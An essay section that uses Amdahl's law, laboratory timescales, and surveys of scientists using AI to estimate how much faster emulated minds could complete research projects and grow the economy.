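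Most projects mix all four kinds of work. For example, a chemist thinks of a molecule, models it, makes it and then waits to see how it affects a mouse. Small, fast manipulators could speed up some of the handling, but they can't move ordinary laboratory equipment.

Speeding up an emulation doesn't speed up the computers it uses, which is easy to overlook because the emulation also runs on a computer. At s = 1,000, a 3 GHz processor completes three million cycles per subjective second, about as many as a home computer of the early 1980s completed in a real second. At s = 1,000,000 it completes 3,000, comparable to ENIAC, the room-sized machine of 1945 that did 5,000 additions a second. A simulation that runs for six hours keeps an emulation at s = 1,000 waiting for 250 subjective days.

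More processors shorten the wait if the calculation divides into independent parts, but they cost money, and the emulation needs many of the same chips for its own brain. Mihai Codreanu, a research economist at Google, makes a similar point about AI tools in an interview in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026). Researchers in computational fields can do everything from the idea to the test on a computer, but access to computing power and the cost of large simulations still hold them back.

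### Experiments in subjective time

Amodei estimates that many cell cultures and chemical reactions take days or weeks, animal studies take months, and studies of people take years or decades. *A new golden age of discovery* (2024) says that finding the structure of a single protein by X-ray crystallography can take years and cost about $100,000. The table uses one value from each range. Its first two rows are typical textbook figures.

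| Experiment | Calendar time | Subjective time at s = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gut bacteria double in number | 20 minutes | 2 weeks |
| Human cells in a dish divide once | 1 day | 2.7 years |
| A cell culture or a slow reaction | 1 week | 19 years |
| An animal study | 3 months | 250 years |
| Approval of the COVID mRNA vaccines | 9 months | 750 years |
| A difficult protein structure | 2 years | 2,000 years |
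| A long-term study of human health | 20 years | 20,000 years |

The vaccines were unusually quick. Amodei thinks regulators could have approved them in about two months, which would still be 167 years for the emulation. He also points out that many trials are long because the drugs barely work. If a cancer drug adds only a few months of life, researchers need many patients to tell its effect from chance. Better drugs would shorten trials somewhat, because their effects would be clear sooner.

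Pausing the emulation would spare it these waits, but the result would arrive on the same date.

### Running many experiments at once

Machines have run laboratory tests in parallel for years. *Think Twice* describes one that tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 nanolitres of each. If a test takes a week, the machine produces 1,536 results a week, and a warehouse full of such machines could produce millions.

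How much time this saves depends on whether the later tests need the results of the earlier ones. Suppose a researcher wants to find the lowest of 1,024 doses of a drug that kills a bacterium, and each test takes a week. Testing the middle dose first, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on, takes ten tests in ten rounds. With m tests per round, each round divides the remaining doses into m + 1 groups, so r rounds are enough if

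(m + 1)^r ≥ 1,024

| Rounds | Tests per round | Total tests | Calendar time | Subjective time at s = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 weeks | 192 years |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 5 weeks | 96 years |
| 2 | 31 | 62 | 2 weeks | 38 years |
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 1 week | 19 years |

Going from ten rounds to five takes only five extra tests, but going from two to one takes 961. Running more tests to save rounds is worthwhile for an emulation as long as the tests are cheap, and it would probably run far more "wasteful" experiments than a human scientist does. The answer would still take at least a week, however many tests it ran.

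The trick also works only because the researcher can list every possible next test in advance. Often the next experiment needs a physical product of the last one. Geneticists traditionally move a mutation from one strain of mouse into another by crossing the mice for ten generations, which takes two and a half to three years however many cages they have. In other cases the last result raises a question that nobody had planned to study, such as why a drug that kills the bacterium also damages the liver.

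A better method can shorten a chain of steps even when extra equipment can't. Geneticists can move the mutation in about five generations instead of ten by testing each generation's DNA and breeding only from the most suitable animals. With CRISPR, they can often edit the second strain directly and skip most of the breeding. Both methods fit Amodei's view that a short-run limit may be easier to get around later, but developing them also took experiments.

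### Choosing better experiments

If a fraction p of candidate drugs works and a laboratory tests them one at a time, it needs 1/p tests on average to find one that works. Raising p from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 cuts the average from 100 tests to 10. Thinking longer before each test could plausibly raise p this much, and an emulation at s = 1,000 can think for 19 years during a week-long test.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Peltz chose two drugs from long experience, and an AI system called Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of the AI's three reduced scarring and also promoted liver cell regrowth. But five drugs are very few. If two of the five were going to work regardless of who picked them, the chance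 that both would be among the AI's three is 30 per cent.

In another case from Google DeepMind, the gain was smaller than it looks. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how certain bacteria spread resistance to antibiotics. Before they had published the answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, and within two days it listed the same explanation first among five. Co-Scientist had not tested the explanation, and the team could recognise it as right at once because they had already done the experiments. Having the list at the start might have saved them years of looking in the wrong places, but they would still have needed time to prove the explanation.

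However well researchers choose their experiments, someone has to run at least one. Better choice therefore helps most in searches with very many possible answers, and it does not shorten a 20-year study that researchers already know they need.

### Getting more from old results

Some experiments are unnecessary because somebody has already done them. Google DeepMind (2024) used its language model Gemini to extract specific data from the relevant part of a collection of 200,000 papers within a day. Reading the whole collection at half an hour per paper would take a person 100,000 hours. An emulation running at s = 1,000 and reading for eight hours of each subjective day would finish in 34 subjective years, or just under two calendar weeks.

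CRISPR's 25-year delay suggests that the literature contains useful connections that nobody has noticed. A single emulation might find some of them, because it could become an expert in ten fields where a human career allows one or two. But rereading old results can't supply measurements that nobody made. Amodei, who used to collect data on proteins, says biology is usually short of clear data that isolates one effect from thousands of others.

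### Simulation in place of experiment

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is probably the best case of software replacing slow experiments. According to *A new golden age of discovery*, the AlphaFold database offers 200 million predicted structures, free and immediately. In 2008 Kelly quoted "crack the protein folding problem" as part of a fantasy about instant progress, so AlphaFold is evidence for his opponents on this point. But AlphaFold learned from structures that crystallographers had measured over several decades, so its fast predictions depend on slow experiments that people had already done.

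A commenter on a later posting of Kelly's essay objects that once a good enough model includes part of the world, experimenting on the model is thinking. That is fair for questions the model can answer. *Think Twice* likewise expects fast minds to verify each part of a model once and then use it at full speed indefinitely. But Kelly's fourth step still applies to everything new. A model of ageing validated only against data on cells might be wrong about whole people, and the way to find out is to observe people as they age.

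The simulation also has to run faster than the thing it simulates. Simulations of bridges and aircraft wings often do, but detailed simulations of molecules are extremely slow. Each step typically covers about two femtoseconds, or two millionths of a billionth of a second. Even on a special machine that finishes a step in two microseconds, simulating one second of molecular motion would take 5 × 10^14 steps and more than 30 years. To save time, researchers need a shortcut such as AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how its atoms get there, and each shortcut has to be checked separately.

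### Faster signs of slow outcomes

Ageing takes decades, so a trial that measures how long people live takes decades too. Amodei suggests that the most important missing tool may be a reliable biomarker of ageing, a measurement that shows early whether a treatment is working. If a blood test could show this after six months, 40 rounds of trials would fit into the 20 years of one ordinary study.

Amodei adds that the biomarker must not be "Goodhart-able". Goodhart's law is that a measure often stops being a good guide once people aim at it. In the 1980s, for example, doctors gave certain drugs to people who had survived a heart attack, because irregular heartbeats after an attack were a sign of danger and the drugs suppressed them. In a later large trial, more patients died on the drugs than on the placebo.

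Researchers therefore have to compare the quick sign with the slow outcome at least once. This could take decades, but old data can help. Some health studies have kept frozen blood samples for decades and recorded what happened to the donors, so researchers could measure a new biomarker in the samples today and see how well it predicts illness and death. This would show that the marker follows natural ageing, but a new drug could still improve the marker without lengthening life, as happened with the heart patients. Some long trials would therefore have to continue in the background.

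### Automated laboratories

Robots can remove the delays caused by manual work and limited working hours. In 2020, chemists at the University of Liverpool reported that a mobile robot ran 688 experiments in eight days to find better light-driven catalysts. A search program used the results so far to choose each new batch, and it found mixtures six times as active as those it started with.

A laboratory can also get more information from each reaction. In 2025, engineers at North Carolina State University described an automated system that makes tiny crystals in a flowing liquid and takes a reading every half second, instead of waiting for the reaction to finish and measuring once. It collected at least ten times as much data as earlier systems of its kind, although the reactions went no faster.

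OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported in February 2026 that the language model GPT-5 had designed experiments for Ginkgo's robots, which tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein without living cells. The best mixtures cut the cost of the protein by 40 per cent. The robots ran the tests in six rounds of about 6,000 mixtures each, and an emulation would also want a few large rounds. But cell-free mixtures suit robots very well because they need no animals or weeks of growth.

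Researchers can so far automate only limited kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry, and work with animals is much harder to automate, according to James Zou of Stanford, who builds virtual laboratories run by AI (Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 2026). He also says that existing automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. Google DeepMind, which is investing in such laboratories, says that they suit only some fields and that even a fully automated one has to wait for cells to grow and reactions to finish.

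A robot that works day and night does three times as much as a person on an eight-hour shift, and it may also work faster. But if the cells need four days, the best it can do is start the next experiment as soon as they are ready.

### When ideas arrive faster than tests

Some scientists who use AI have already found that thinking gets easier while testing does not. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States. On average, they said AI saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 per cent said it had shrunk.

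Hall reports that 44 per cent of respondents also said their main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments or data collection. According to Gamble, nearly a quarter of respondents named physical experiments or data collection as the bottleneck, and closer to a third did in the physical sciences and engineering.

This is what Kelly's argument predicts, but the evidence is modest. The scientists came from online panels that may have attracted heavy users of AI, and they estimated their own time savings and backlogs. Codreanu and colleagues did not assess the quality of the hypotheses waiting to be tested, although Codreanu told Gamble that many seemed worth considering. A longer list of hypotheses may help if it contains better ideas than the old one. It slows research only when people spend time on it that they could have spent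 on tests.

Checking the results uses up part of the time that AI saves. Codreanu told Hall that 89 per cent of those who saved time with AI spent more than a tenth of that time checking the results, and 46 per cent spent more than a quarter. A computer can often check a mathematical proof, but a biologist who wants to check what a predicted protein does has to run an experiment, making the protein and trying it in a living system.

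Usage records suggest that AI is helping least with the parts of experimental work where help is most needed. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use.

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) estimated how much AI could raise scientific output in each field. It modelled output under a fixed research budget, using data from 207,000 research sessions and a survey of 528 scientists. If everyone used today's AI fully, output would rise about two-fold in computer science and 1.4-fold in chemistry. If AI did all the non-physical work, output would rise 15- to 16-fold in fields such as mathematics and computer science, but only three- to four-fold in biology, chemistry and materials science, where physical tasks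 take about 40 per cent of researchers' time. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that these gains come from a model and have not been observed, and that the model doesn't fully count the cost of equipment and materials.

The upper limit of 16 is the ratio of two assumed prices. According to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026), these are $95 for an hour of a researcher's work and about $6 for AI to do the same work. Halving the price of AI would double the limit.

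The same prices can be used to check the figure for laboratory sciences. If every project still needed the same physical work, its cost would fall to 0.4 + 0.6/16, or about 0.44 of the old level, and a fixed budget would pay for 2.3 times as many projects. Anthropic's figure is three to four, presumably because scientists in its model can replace some physical work with cheaper thinking, for example by analysing each experiment more thoroughly. That may be realistic, but it is an assumption about how well the methods above will work.

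### From AI tools to emulations

The scientists in these surveys think at normal speed and use AI for part of their work. An emulation would do all its thinking s times faster, including planning experiments and checking written results, so its backlog should be much longer than theirs. If it had one testable idea per subjective day at s = 1,000, it would have 7,000 a week. A laboratory that could finish ten tests a week would test one idea in 700, and the emulation would spend most of its effort choosing which ideas to test.

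An emulation might also be better than a language model at choosing experiments. Google DeepMind says that language models lack tacit knowledge, such as the practical skill that lets an experienced scientist get a difficult cell line to grow. A faithful emulation of that scientist would have this knowledge from the start, though it might lose some of the benefit by working through robots.

A bigger difference is that AI tools produce ideas cheaply as well as quickly, whereas keeping an emulation running through a week-long experiment would cost about $3.4 million, even at the 2026 memo's lowest estimate of $20,000 an hour. Its employer would probably pause it and spend some of the savings on more equipment, to answer more questions with each round of tests. A long list of untested ideas would then be a sign that the emulation had been left running when it should have been paused.

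Anthropic's 40 per cent is a share of researchers' working hours, so the share of a biology project that has to pass at physical speed could be well above it. A dish that spends the night in an incubator takes up 12 hours of calendar time but almost no working time, because the biologist sleeps or works on another project. For an emulation at s = 1,000, the same night lasts 500 subjective days, and if the next step depends on the dish, the project has to wait that long.

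## Calculating the useful speedup

Suppose a project takes a biologist 30 days, including three spent only waiting for cells to grow. An emulation at s = 1,000 does the other 27 days' work in 39 minutes, but the cells still take three days to grow. The project therefore takes three days and 39 minutes, which is about ten times faster.

Computer designers faced the same limit in the 1960s, when some wanted to speed up calculations by sharing each one among many processors. Amdahl (1967) replied that some of the work can't be shared because its steps must run in sequence. He estimated that moving and organising data took up 40 per cent of the instructions a computer carried out, and that designers might halve that share but were very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. This work alone would limit the speedup from extra processors to a factor of five to seven.

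Amdahl made his case in words, and others turned it into the formula now known as Amdahl's law. In *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, Hill and Marty (2017) give the example of a program that spends 75 per cent of its time in one function. Making that function infinitely fast makes the whole program only four times faster.

### The formula

Let the project's original duration, with everyone working at normal speed, be 1. The real-time share f has to pass at physical speed. The rest, 1 − f, is thinking, reading, writing and anything else that can happen inside the simulation, and the emulation does it w times faster, where w is the smaller of the speedup s and the world speed limit v. Better instruments or better planning may also make the real-time share r times faster. The new duration is

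f/r + (1 − f)/w

and the useful speedup is the old duration divided by the new one:

U = 1 / (f/r + (1 − f)/w)

If nothing speeds up the real-time share, r is 1. It can be less than 1 if, for example, the emulation has to work through a robot that is clumsier than a human hand. The next table uses r = 1 and w = s, the case where the simulated world keeps pace with the brain.

| Real-time share, f | U at s = 10 | U at s = 1,000 | U at s = 1,000,000 |
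|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

U can't exceed r/f, however fast the mind is. If the real-time share is 10 per cent, an emulation at s = 10 gets more than half of the maximum U, and raising s from 1,000 to a million increases U by about one per cent.

To find out how small f must be for an emulation to keep half its speedup, set U = s/2 and r = 1. The answer is

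f = 1/(s − 1)

or roughly 1/s. In a 30-day project, that allows a little over three days of waiting at s = 10, 43 minutes at s = 1,000 and 2.6 seconds at s = 1,000,000. A single telephone call would use up the allowance at a million.

A slow simulated world reduces U further. If v is 20, close to the best speed of a single simulated robot today, then w is also 20, even for an emulation whose brain could run at 1,000. With f = 10 per cent, U falls from 9.9 to 6.9. Making the simulated world 50 times faster would restore U to 9.9, but halving the real-time share would raise it to 10.3 without speeding up the world.

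### Speeding up the laboratory

In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) use almost the same formula for AI systems. Their example is a 36-month research project with 24 months of thinking and 12 of laboratory work. Three of the laboratory months can't be shortened because they depend on the speed of processes in cells and animals.

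If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster and robots make the other nine laboratory months 25 times faster, the project takes

24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 3.6 months

and U is 10. The three fixed months grow from 8 per cent of the project to 83 per cent. Replacing the AI with an emulation at s = 1,000,000 would raise U only to 10.7. Without the robots, the laboratory work would still take 12 months and U would be about 3.

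The 25-fold figure is optimistic. Hebenstreit and colleagues took it from the upper range of published results, mostly for test-tube work, and seven of the eight senior researchers they consulted thought it too high for running experiments. The 24 months of "thinking" also include waiting for other people, such as for ethics approval, which takes 50 to 138 days on average. If a committee working at human speed takes up three of those months, U falls from 10 to 5.5.

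Much of this delay is waiting. One study cited in the same paper put peer review at 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on each review per round. A journal could therefore make peer review far faster by getting reviewers to start at once, even if nobody thought faster.

### Thinking while waiting

The formula adds thinking time to waiting time, as if the emulation never did both at once. If it could do all its thinking during the waits, the project would last only as long as the slower of the two:

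U = 1 / max(f/r, (1 − f)/w)

Overlapping thinking and waiting can at most double U, because the sum of two durations is never more than twice the longer one. At s = 1,000 and r = 1, overlapping raises U from 9.9 to 10 when f is 10 per cent, and from 91 to 100 when f is 1 per cent. U doubles from 500 to 1,000 only when f is near 0.1 per cent, where thinking and waiting take equally long.

Real projects will gain less, because some thinking has to wait for the results. Computer engineers have measured a similar shortfall when processors calculate and exchange data at the same time. *Breaking Routing And Inter-device Dependencies in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) covers large AI models split across several processors. In one of its tests, the exchange took 88 milliseconds, and 82 milliseconds of calculation could run at the same time. Perfect overlap would have made the whole job only 1.39 times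 faster, because other calculations could not overlap with the exchange. The measured gain was smaller, partly because calculations took longer when they ran during the exchange.

### Thinking more to wait less

The formula also assumes a fixed plan, which a fast mind has good reason to change. At s = 1,000 and f = 10 per cent, thinking takes up less than one per cent of the shortened project, so doubling the thought shortens the project overall if it removes just one per cent of the waiting. If ten times as much thought halved the waiting, U would rise from 9.9 to about 17.

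Drug development provides some evidence that better preparation can avoid failed experiments. According to *Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs* (Roland, 2026), 75 per cent of drugs that small companies developed with AI passed the first phase of human trials, a much higher rate than for similar companies' other drugs. They did no worse in the second phase, so the companies had not simply postponed the failures. But the group was small, Roland's employer sells services to drug companies, and development as a whole did not get faster.

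Gustafson (1988) raised a broader objection to treating projects as fixed in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*. He pointed out that people who get a bigger computer usually use it on a bigger problem. His group at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physics programs on 1,024 processors. Between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent of the work had to run in sequence, so Amdahl's formula would limit the speedup to between 110 and 200. The group got speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 by enlarging the problems to suit the machine, for example with finer grids.

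An emulation could do likewise. If it kept to the original 30 days and spent three of them waiting, the other 27 would give it 74 subjective years to think. That would help greatly with a subject that rewards decades of thought. But a physics program can nearly always use a finer grid, whereas a person choosing between only two treatments may soon run out of useful things to consider. U measures how much sooner the same project finishes, so assessing a better result on the same date requires a different measure.

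### Many short calls

Two projects with the same f can have different useful speedups if one of them involves more interruptions. Suppose the emulation has to change speed for every contact with people, and each change there and back costs a calendar time c. With n contacts in a project that originally lasted T, the formula becomes

U = 1 / (f/r + (1 − f)/w + nc/T)

In a 30-day project, one per cent is 7.2 hours. The emulation could spend it in one long meeting or in 432 one-minute calls. If changing speed takes two minutes per contact, U stays at 91 with the single meeting, but with the calls the speed changes add 14.4 hours and reduce U to 32.

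If the emulation had to move to different hardware and back for each call, at 50 minutes each way, the calls would add 30 days. The project would take slightly longer than if the emulation had worked at human speed throughout. Pausing, leaving a slow copy to take the calls, or saving up questions for a single meeting would avoid most of this delay.

### Eight years for a three-day wait

Calendar time, computing cost and the emulation's subjective waiting time need to be calculated separately. A project that finishes ten times sooner isn't necessarily ten times cheaper, and it may be miserable for the emulation.

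Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, up to at least a million times human speed. If so, a day's worth of brain activity costs about the same whether it takes a day or 86 seconds. The next table therefore measures computing in days of brain activity for the 30-day project with three days of waiting.

| What the emulation does | Calendar time | Computing, in days of brain activity | Subjective waiting |
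|---|---|---|---|
| Works at s = 1 throughout | 30 days | 30 | 3 days |
| Works at s = 1,000 and keeps running while it waits | 3 days 39 minutes | 3,027 | 8.2 years |
| Works at s = 1,000 and slows to s = 1 while it waits | 3 days 39 minutes | 30 | 3 days |
| Works at s = 1,000 and pauses while it waits | 3 days 39 minutes | 27 | none |

The last three rows have the same useful speedup, but the emulation that keeps running uses 112 times as much computing as the one that pauses, and it lives through more than eight years to do 27 days of work.

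Pausing wastes hardware unless someone else can use it. A computer that can run the emulation at 1,000 times real time is busy for 39 minutes and then idle for three days. About 112 such projects could take turns on it if their busy periods didn't overlap. A single emulation could also work on other projects during the wait, which would last eight years for it. It would need plenty of work that involved almost no waiting, and might have trouble remembering the first project by the time the cells were ready.

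### Four jobs

The values of f below are assumptions, chosen to be plausible for one example of each job. All four examples use r = 1. The w = 20 column shows what happens if a slow simulated world holds back a faster brain.

| Job | Original duration | Must pass at physical speed | f | U at w = 10 | w = 20 | w = 1,000 | w = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A proof | 1 year | 1 hour | 0.01% | 10 | 20 | 900 | 8,700 |
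| A large program | 2 years | 3 weeks | 2.9% | 7.9 | 13 | 34 | 35 |
| A drug | 15 years | 10 years | 67% | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A negotiation | 30 days | 18 days | 60% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The mathematician working on a proof needs nothing from outside except an hour of computer time to check it. Programs such as Lean can do this if the mathematician writes the proof in a formal language. According to *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), such automatic checking has removed a critical bottleneck in mathematics that other sciences still face. At s = 1,000, a year's work takes less than ten hours. At s = 1,000,000, the thinking takes about half a minute, so nearly all the time is spent on the hour of checking.

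The result depends heavily on when the job counts as finished. In Hebenstreit and colleagues' data, a paper takes an average of 199 days to go from preprint to publication. If the mathematician must also wait for publication, U at s = 1,000 falls from 900 to 2.8.

Working on a proof is also the job that a slow simulated body delays most. Since the work requires only reading and writing, the emulation could do it in a very plain room with little physics, at least for as long as it could tolerate being there.

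**A large program.** Compiling and testing take one week, on computers that don't speed up with the emulation, and letting people try the program takes two more. At s = 1,000, the job takes 22 days. If nobody needs to try the program before release, U rises from 34 to about 95. The programmer can also prepare many changes and test them in parallel. For much the same reason, Hanson expects fast emulations to favour software that can run on many processors at once. He also thinks some emulations might spend their whole subjective lives building one system.

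Hiring more programmers would not have the same effect. Communications of the ACM (2019) describes a set of studies and cost models in which extra spending can never shorten a software project by more than 25 per cent, which corresponds to a U of 1.3. A fast emulation is not bound by this limit because it does the steps that depend on one another sooner, without having to explain them to new colleagues.

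*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies Amdahl's law to AI agents that need people to instruct them and check their work. In that model, the share of decisions that require human judgement limits the gain. An emulated programmer has human judgement, so it could make most of those decisions itself at full speed. Decisions that other people have to make, such as what the customer wants to pay for, would still take as long as they do now.

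Clinical development of a drug, from the first human trial to approval, took a median of ten years in 2025, according to *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) by IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers. This example adds five years of earlier research and assumes that two-thirds of that time is spent thinking, as in Hebenstreit and colleagues' project.

Some of the ten years is time between trials. IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025) put these gaps at 17 months in total, and IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reported that they grew by three months the following year. The example generously assumes that an emulation could do everything that happens in those 20 months at its own speed. That leaves 100 months of trials and 20 months of laboratory work, so U is 1.5. If the gaps stayed the same because managers and regulators still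 had to make decisions, U would be 1.3.

Laboratory robots as good as those in Hebenstreit and colleagues' optimistic case would raise U from 1.5 to 1.7. To raise it much further, the drug maker would have to shorten the trials themselves, most obviously by recruiting patients faster. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) reports that recruitment took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before. Recruiting at more hospitals might shorten it.

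In a negotiation that takes 30 days at human speed, the emulation's side spends 12 days preparing offers. The remaining 18 go on meetings and on waiting while the other side reads, consults its lawyers and sleeps. At s = 1,000, the 12 days shrink to 17 minutes and U is 1.7, barely more than at s = 10. The emulation benefits more from better preparation than from finishing sooner, because between a meeting on Monday and another on Tuesday it can have more than two subjective years to study the other side's position and rehearse its replies. If the people on the other side were emulations running at the same speed, almost all of the 18 days would shrink too.

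### Would faster minds make the economy grow faster?

One of the "myths" about growth that Hanson lists is that fast emulations would greatly increase it. He does expect an economy of emulations to double every few weeks, but mainly for other reasons. Angle Journal's *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015) explains the most important one. Today we can easily build more machines, but raising and training more skilled workers is slow, and the world economy takes about 15 years to double. Factories could produce emulations as quickly as they produce machines, so a shortage of workers would no longer hold back growth.

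Running an emulation faster adds little if the cost rises in proportion to the speed. The money that runs one emulation at 1,000 times human speed could instead run a thousand at normal speed, apart from the cost of their extra memory, and would provide the same number of hours of thought per day. Much of physical production also has to happen in real time. If moving and shaping material takes 90 per cent of the time a factory needs to build a copy of itself, infinitely fast managers would make it grow only about 1.1 times as fast.

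Speeding up researchers may not speed up innovation proportionally, even though research involves so much thinking. In his blog post *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson argues that doubling the number of researchers in a field, or their speed, comes nowhere near doubling useful progress. He says that where economists have measured it, progress seems to grow more like the square root of the number of researchers. By that rule, a thousand times as much research would produce about 32 times as much progress. He adds that most innovation happens outside formal research. His argument doesn't depend on his doubtful forecasts about other kinds of AI.

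The square-root rule treats speed and numbers as interchangeable, which they often are not. A speaker on the podcast Epoch After Hours objects to growth models in which any number of researchers can usefully work at the same time. Engineers can improve an assembly line, but even infinitely many of them couldn't make progress infinitely fast, because they have to see how one change works before they choose the next. A thousand ordinary researchers can't take a thousand such steps in a row any faster than one can, but an emulation at s = 1,000 can if the steps require only thought. The rule may therefore underestimate the benefit of speed in mathematics or software, although it is probably a better guide to fields with many slow experiments.

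Anders Sandberg's 2018 paper *There is plenty of time at the bottom* considers faster computing of all kinds and finds four sources of value: higher productivity, results that arrive while they are still useful, results that arrive earlier, and control of processes that were too fast to control before. Only higher productivity shows up directly in Hanson's comparison of hours of thought per dollar. That comparison could favor a thousand slow forecasters because they produce a flood warning more cheaply, even if the warning arrives after the flood, when it has no value.

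Earlier results can be worth a lot even in ordinary business. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018) studied 459 oil and gas projects and estimated that finishing one a month sooner would cut its cost by $6.3 million on average. Going faster would have saved money in about 88 per cent of the projects. But these companies could still speed up by managing the work better, and the estimate doesn't measure what an emulation would save by thinking faster while the physical work stayed the same.

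The value of finishing early also levels off as U rises. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a U of 10 makes the result of a ten-year project worth 55 per cent more, because it is finished in one year. A U of 1,000 would finish the project in under four days but raise the gain only to 63 per cent.

Sandberg also warns that people may lose control of processes they can't follow, and that fast decisions can be bad if they rest on too little data. An emulation waiting for an experiment could make its decision a subjective century before the result arrives, and it would be tempted to do so if a rival did. Under U, such a decision counts as time saved even if it is wrong.

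Hanson's and Sandberg's views are compatible because a gain for one company need not be a gain for the whole economy. In Hanson's scenario, finishing a project early would be worth far more to a company than it is today. If the economy and investments in it doubled every month, a company that cut a ten-month project to one month could reinvest the proceeds for nine doublings. By the original finish date, it would have 512 times as much as if the project had taken all ten months. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to pay for fast emulations, even if total output would have grown almost as quickly with slow ones.
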